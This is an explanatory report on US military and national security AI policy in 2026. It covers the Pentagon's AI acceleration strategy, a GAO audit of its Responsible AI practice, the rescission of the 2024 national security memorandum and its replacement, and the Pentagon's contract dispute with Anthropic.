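The strategy behind this came out on January 9, 2026, and is one of three memos that the law firm Holland & Knight analyzed in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, although a formal change of name needs Congress.) In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised to reward "AI-first" ways of working and to remove bureaucratic barriers. It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, and an "AI Model Parity" requirement meant to get new models to the military within 30 days of their public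 release. Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates," according to Air University, and told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deployed AI and to report at least monthly.

The strategy also changed what Responsible AI meant. In 2022 the Pentagon had argued that people would be quicker to adopt trustworthy systems. The 2026 strategy added that responsible use means choosing models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military applications, the issue at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Supplier restrictions are one of several possible safeguards, and removing them makes the Pentagon rely more on its own checks. A critic in R Street's *Tech leader* called the strategy's 90-day deadline for setting benchmarks "unrealistic" and asked who would be responsible if an AI model trained on intelligence data leaked or was misused.

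Nextgov/FCW's coverage is hard to trace through these years. A news aggregator carries a summary of Nextgov's *DOD's AI acceleration strategy*, an item on the January strategy that names all seven projects. Quick searches found no Nextgov/FCW story on GenAI.mil, the end of Task Force Lima, the auditors' study or the CDAO's new name. The site may well have covered them, but anyone following the story from 2024 will need its competitors' coverage and the official documents.

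### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, carried out the most detailed outside review. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined whether the Pentagon was putting Responsible AI into practice. A Senate committee had requested the review in a report.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered questions about one AI use case, such as software that recognizes targets. CDAO officials separately told GAO that the department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. They thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The 378 cover AI of every kind, so comparing them with Lugo's 180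 does not show that use had doubled.

All ten components had taken at least one step toward governing their chosen system. But four said none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's six Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment. This may be partly because some of the systems were at an early stage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that it couldn't get Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that companies' models came with too little information about their data and workings.

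Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Finding risks is part of the job, although it sounds alarming in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The four that had found none might deserve closer attention, especially if they hadn't looked carefully.

GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The survey found gaps that existed before the push for speed, but it ended before GenAI.mil and the January strategy, so it can't show whether that push weakened safeguards.

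The findings about the CDAO don't depend on the survey. The Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks had chosen to coordinate generative AI, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The gap began at about the time Task Force Lima closed, when the council was most needed to take up the task force's lessons. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for using generative AI responsibly. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together could have eased. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

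A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. The CDAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring.

GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staff shortage and give the council a charter with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon hadn't carried out either by October 22, and the Pentagon didn't answer when NPR asked when it would. Eight days is too short a time to judge, but the Pentagon's record on similar advice is more telling. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025, according to GAO. The Responsible AI principles are also weaker than they sound. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day,"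 said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review.

### From "artificial" to "super"

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and job titles. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, adopting a new logo and moving from AI.mil to SI.mil. Its programs and contracts would continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

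The new term doesn't describe a new technology. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, and that some experts called the government's usage more aspirational than accurate. The order also doesn't change existing AI regulations.

The redesigned website listed fewer of the office's leaders. In April 2026 the CDAO's site introduced its chief, his deputy and other leaders, including Kaydee James. Vincent (2026) reported in the DefenseScoop article *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the leadership page listed only the top two, Cameron Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command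 and battlefield awareness, or describe the office's other senior positions. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's program director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, said that "reorganizing is normal" but that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". Contractors need to know whom to call, and Congress needs to know whom to question. The office's public site also no longer shows who holds most of its senior jobs, which makes it harder for outsiders to track progress on GAO's staffing recommendation.

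## What did the 2024 national security memorandum on AI require, and what replaced it?

The Responsible AI principles apply only inside the Pentagon, while the president sets the rules for national security systems across the government. In October 2024 President Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster, banned nine uses of it in those systems and required safeguards for other risky uses. President Trump rescinded those rules in June 2026. His memorandum also pushes adoption, but it has no comparable list of bans and leaves the detailed rules to a later policy. Much of what it adds concerns AI suppliers, particularly their power to restrict how the government uses their AI.

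### Biden's aims and the testing of new models

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing AI.

Officials presented this as a way to speed AI up. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) started from the premise that advances in the most capable models would soon matter for national security and foreign policy. Officials hoped to get more agencies using the technology and to keep any advantage over China, according to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* (2024). Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National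 Security Interests*, quoted the administration's wish to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". Biden argued for the safeguards on the grounds that AI without enough protection could do harm even if nobody intended it. A quick search found no Nextgov/FCW story from October 2024 on the memorandum to compare with the text.

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main contact for companies that agreed to have their most advanced models tested. Within 180 days the institute was to try to test at least two models before their public release. It would look for any ability to help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. It would report the risks it found to the developer and the president's national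 security adviser. The Department of Energy would test for nuclear dangers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, would run classified tests for cyber threats.

An agency that wanted to use a model for national security work had to judge whether it was good enough, and the institute had no say in that decision. A model that wouldn't help someone make a bioweapon could still be very bad at reading satellite images.

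Each agency also needed a chief AI officer, a governance board of senior officials, staff training and adequate protection for whistleblowers. Departments had 180 days to write their own guidance, which they were to publish where feasible. The main departments were also to report to the president on what they had done every year for at least five years.

### How an agency was supposed to check a use case

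The detailed rules were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It applied to AI only when the AI was a component of a national security system, and a separate Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

Suppose DHS wanted a tool on a classified network to compare refugee applicants with intelligence files and flag suspected terrorists. It would first check whether the use was prohibited. The tool couldn't make the final decision on anyone's refugee status. DHS also couldn't use it to target people based solely on their exercise of protected rights, such as free speech, or to disadvantage them unlawfully because of their religion or national origin. The tool would pass this check if an officer made the decision and the flags came from evidence of actual threats.

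Agencies also couldn't use AI to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They couldn't use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The second step was to ask whether the use was "high impact", a label that DHS also applies in its AI inventory. In the framework, this label covered risks to national security as well as to people's rights and safety. Agencies had to presume that certain listed uses were high impact, including labeling someone a suspected terrorist and determining someone's immigration classification, so the refugee tool would almost certainly qualify.

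The department would then have to apply the minimum safeguards before using the tool. It would write a risk assessment explaining what the tool was for, why it was better than the alternatives, how it might fail and whether the data behind it were reliable. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the department shouldn't use the tool. The department would also test the tool in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it where practicable, and check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. It would train the officers too, partly so they didn't trust the tool too much.

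A hypothetical example shows why that training matters. Suppose a million people apply, 100 of them are real threats, and the tool catches 99 of those but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the 99 threats. An officer who accepted every flag would be wrong in roughly 99% of those cases, even though the tool classifies 99% of all applicants correctly.

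Once the tool was in use, the department would keep monitoring it and include it in an annual inventory for the national security adviser. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The department's head and the national security adviser had to be told of any waiver within three days. The waiver power didn't cover the bans, unlike the one in the DHS directive, which has covered bans since September 2026.

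The framework's main weaknesses for civil liberties were its wording and enforcement. Several bans covered only "unlawful" conduct or decisions based "solely" on one factor, so an agency could track a protester if it also had another reason. The official who promoted AI within an agency also oversaw compliance and granted waivers. Departments had to publish the number of waivers but could withhold the reasons to protect intelligence sources. Nobody could sue to enforce the framework, so the administration relied on oversight by each agency's own staff, including privacy and civil liberties officers. This oversight was a real check, though not an independent one, and included annual reports that were to be public as far as secrecy allowed.

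The safeguards were due to take effect in April 2025, three months into Trump's term, so his appointees would have to apply them.

### What Trump ordered instead

Nextgov/FCW's story on the 2026 memorandum focused on faster adoption and on protecting American models from theft. DiMolfetta explained one form of theft, distillation, in which developers use one AI system to query another repeatedly so they can build an imitation of it. In April, the White House had accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale". The memorandum gave security officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises to find weaknesses in models, help with vetting staff and better security for data centers.

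The story is broadly accurate on these points. It gives intelligence analysis and cyber threat detection as examples of where officials should look for uses of AI. Neither is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but that is minor. More seriously, the story doesn't mention that Trump had rescinded the 2024 memorandum, ordered a new autonomous weapons policy or set new terms for AI companies.

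The first of those terms is that agencies should buy from several suppliers. Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from more than one company.

Second, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is demanding because companies often run their models on their own or rented computers and update them regularly, so they can change a model or cut off a customer at any time. An agency might need its own copy of the model, or at least a contract that forbids unapproved changes. The wording also leaves unclear whether the requirement covers models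 trained to refuse some requests. A refusal arguably "prevents use", but if the government knew about it when it bought the model, the company hasn't changed anything.

Third, agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. If national security requires it, an agency can keep such a company under a waiver of up to a year, but it must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

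Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping all this within the law. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed "ideological bias" or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The memorandum's list of definitions doesn't include "ideological bias".

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both connect its contract terms to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz was a Pentagon official working on emerging technology.

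On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which marks it as a security problem, and turned to other suppliers.

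The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Trump made the general argument for this in the memorandum, writing that personnel need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". On that view, decisions about lawful missions belong to elected leaders and the chain of command, and a software supplier shouldn't get a veto. Anthropic wanted limits that applied even to uses the law might allow. The two positions differed in practice because Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, so a weapon could pass the Pentagon's review even though Anthropic had refused to support it.

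Nguyen separates two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once it is in use, and what the government may lawfully do with it. The memorandum gives the government control. It also bars unlawful surveillance, but doesn't specify who decides what is unlawful when the company and the government disagree. Nguyen lists the AI company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates, and thinks Congress should decide.

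Horowitz asked how the country gains by losing a leading AI company's technology and talent. The question was pointed in June 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can rapidly find weaknesses in computer networks, had become a major driver of the government's discussions about AI and cyber operations, DiMolfetta reported. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in a legal battle at that time, though the case may well have progressed since.

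### The autonomous weapons deadline

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person controlling them. He also told it to review the policy every year after that. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how the military develops, tests and uses such weapons. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through this oversight process.

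Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, thought 90 days might be too short. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. American forces could also lose their bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. His questions, which he asked Hegseth to answer by June 26, included whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

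There was also a good case for an update. Horowitz said that people already expected one and that it made sense because the technology was changing so fast. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon is out of date because it should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. A revision that only removed steps would do what Gallego feared, but one that broadened the definition in this way could bring more systems under review.

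Searches found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update, and none that it had missed the deadline, so the outcome isn't clear.

### Comparing the two memoranda

| | 2024 memorandum and framework | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The AI Safety Institute tests new models if companies agree; agencies test their own high-impact uses | The Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director write standard test methods; agencies plan a national security test range |
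| Prohibited uses | Nine specific bans | No detailed list; general bars on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Oversight | Chief AI officers, governance boards, privacy officers and annual inventories | Commanders and agency heads, plus a governance policy due by September 3, 2026 |
| Vendors | Simpler purchasing, more competition and measures of safety | Several suppliers, no power to disable systems, and termination for repeated violations |

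The two administrations' approaches to testing differ less than Nguyen's description suggests. Nguyen describes Biden's approach as voluntary testing through a civilian standards body and Trump's as testing within the national security agencies. That is fair for tests of new commercial models, but Biden had already left agencies to test their own uses of AI and had assigned classified testing to the NSA and the Department of Energy. Voluntary review also exists under Trump. DiMolfetta reported that a separate executive order encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release.

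Waivers, which let agencies skip safeguards under the 2024 memorandum, now let them keep suppliers that the 2026 memorandum would otherwise require them to drop.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), focuses on the loss of the framework. It argues that Trump promised to respect civil liberties but gave agencies little idea how to do so. The text of Trump's memorandum does omit the nine bans and the minimum safeguards. But EPIC doesn't mention that Trump also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. The policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary federal systems. It could restore many of the safeguards or very few.

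EPIC also objected to references to the privacy of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The memorandum does use that phrase, which is narrower than the 2024 framework's usual "individuals". The wording can't take away noncitizens' constitutional rights, and the memorandum separately requires agencies to follow the Constitution and the law. It is uncertain whether officials will read the phrase as permission to be less careful with noncitizens.

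Nguyen and Horowitz were more favorable. Nguyen thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off", and pointed to its requirements that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The text does include those requirements, but it doesn't show that agencies can meet them. Horowitz found "more continuity than change". That is true of human responsibility and the push for adoption, but not of the specific bans. He also doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy based on accountability, because it had spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no limits.

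Both wanted Congress to stay involved. Nguyen proposed putting the surveillance ban, the testing and accountability measures, and the revised weapons rules into law so that a later president could not cancel them unilaterally, as Trump did with Biden's framework.
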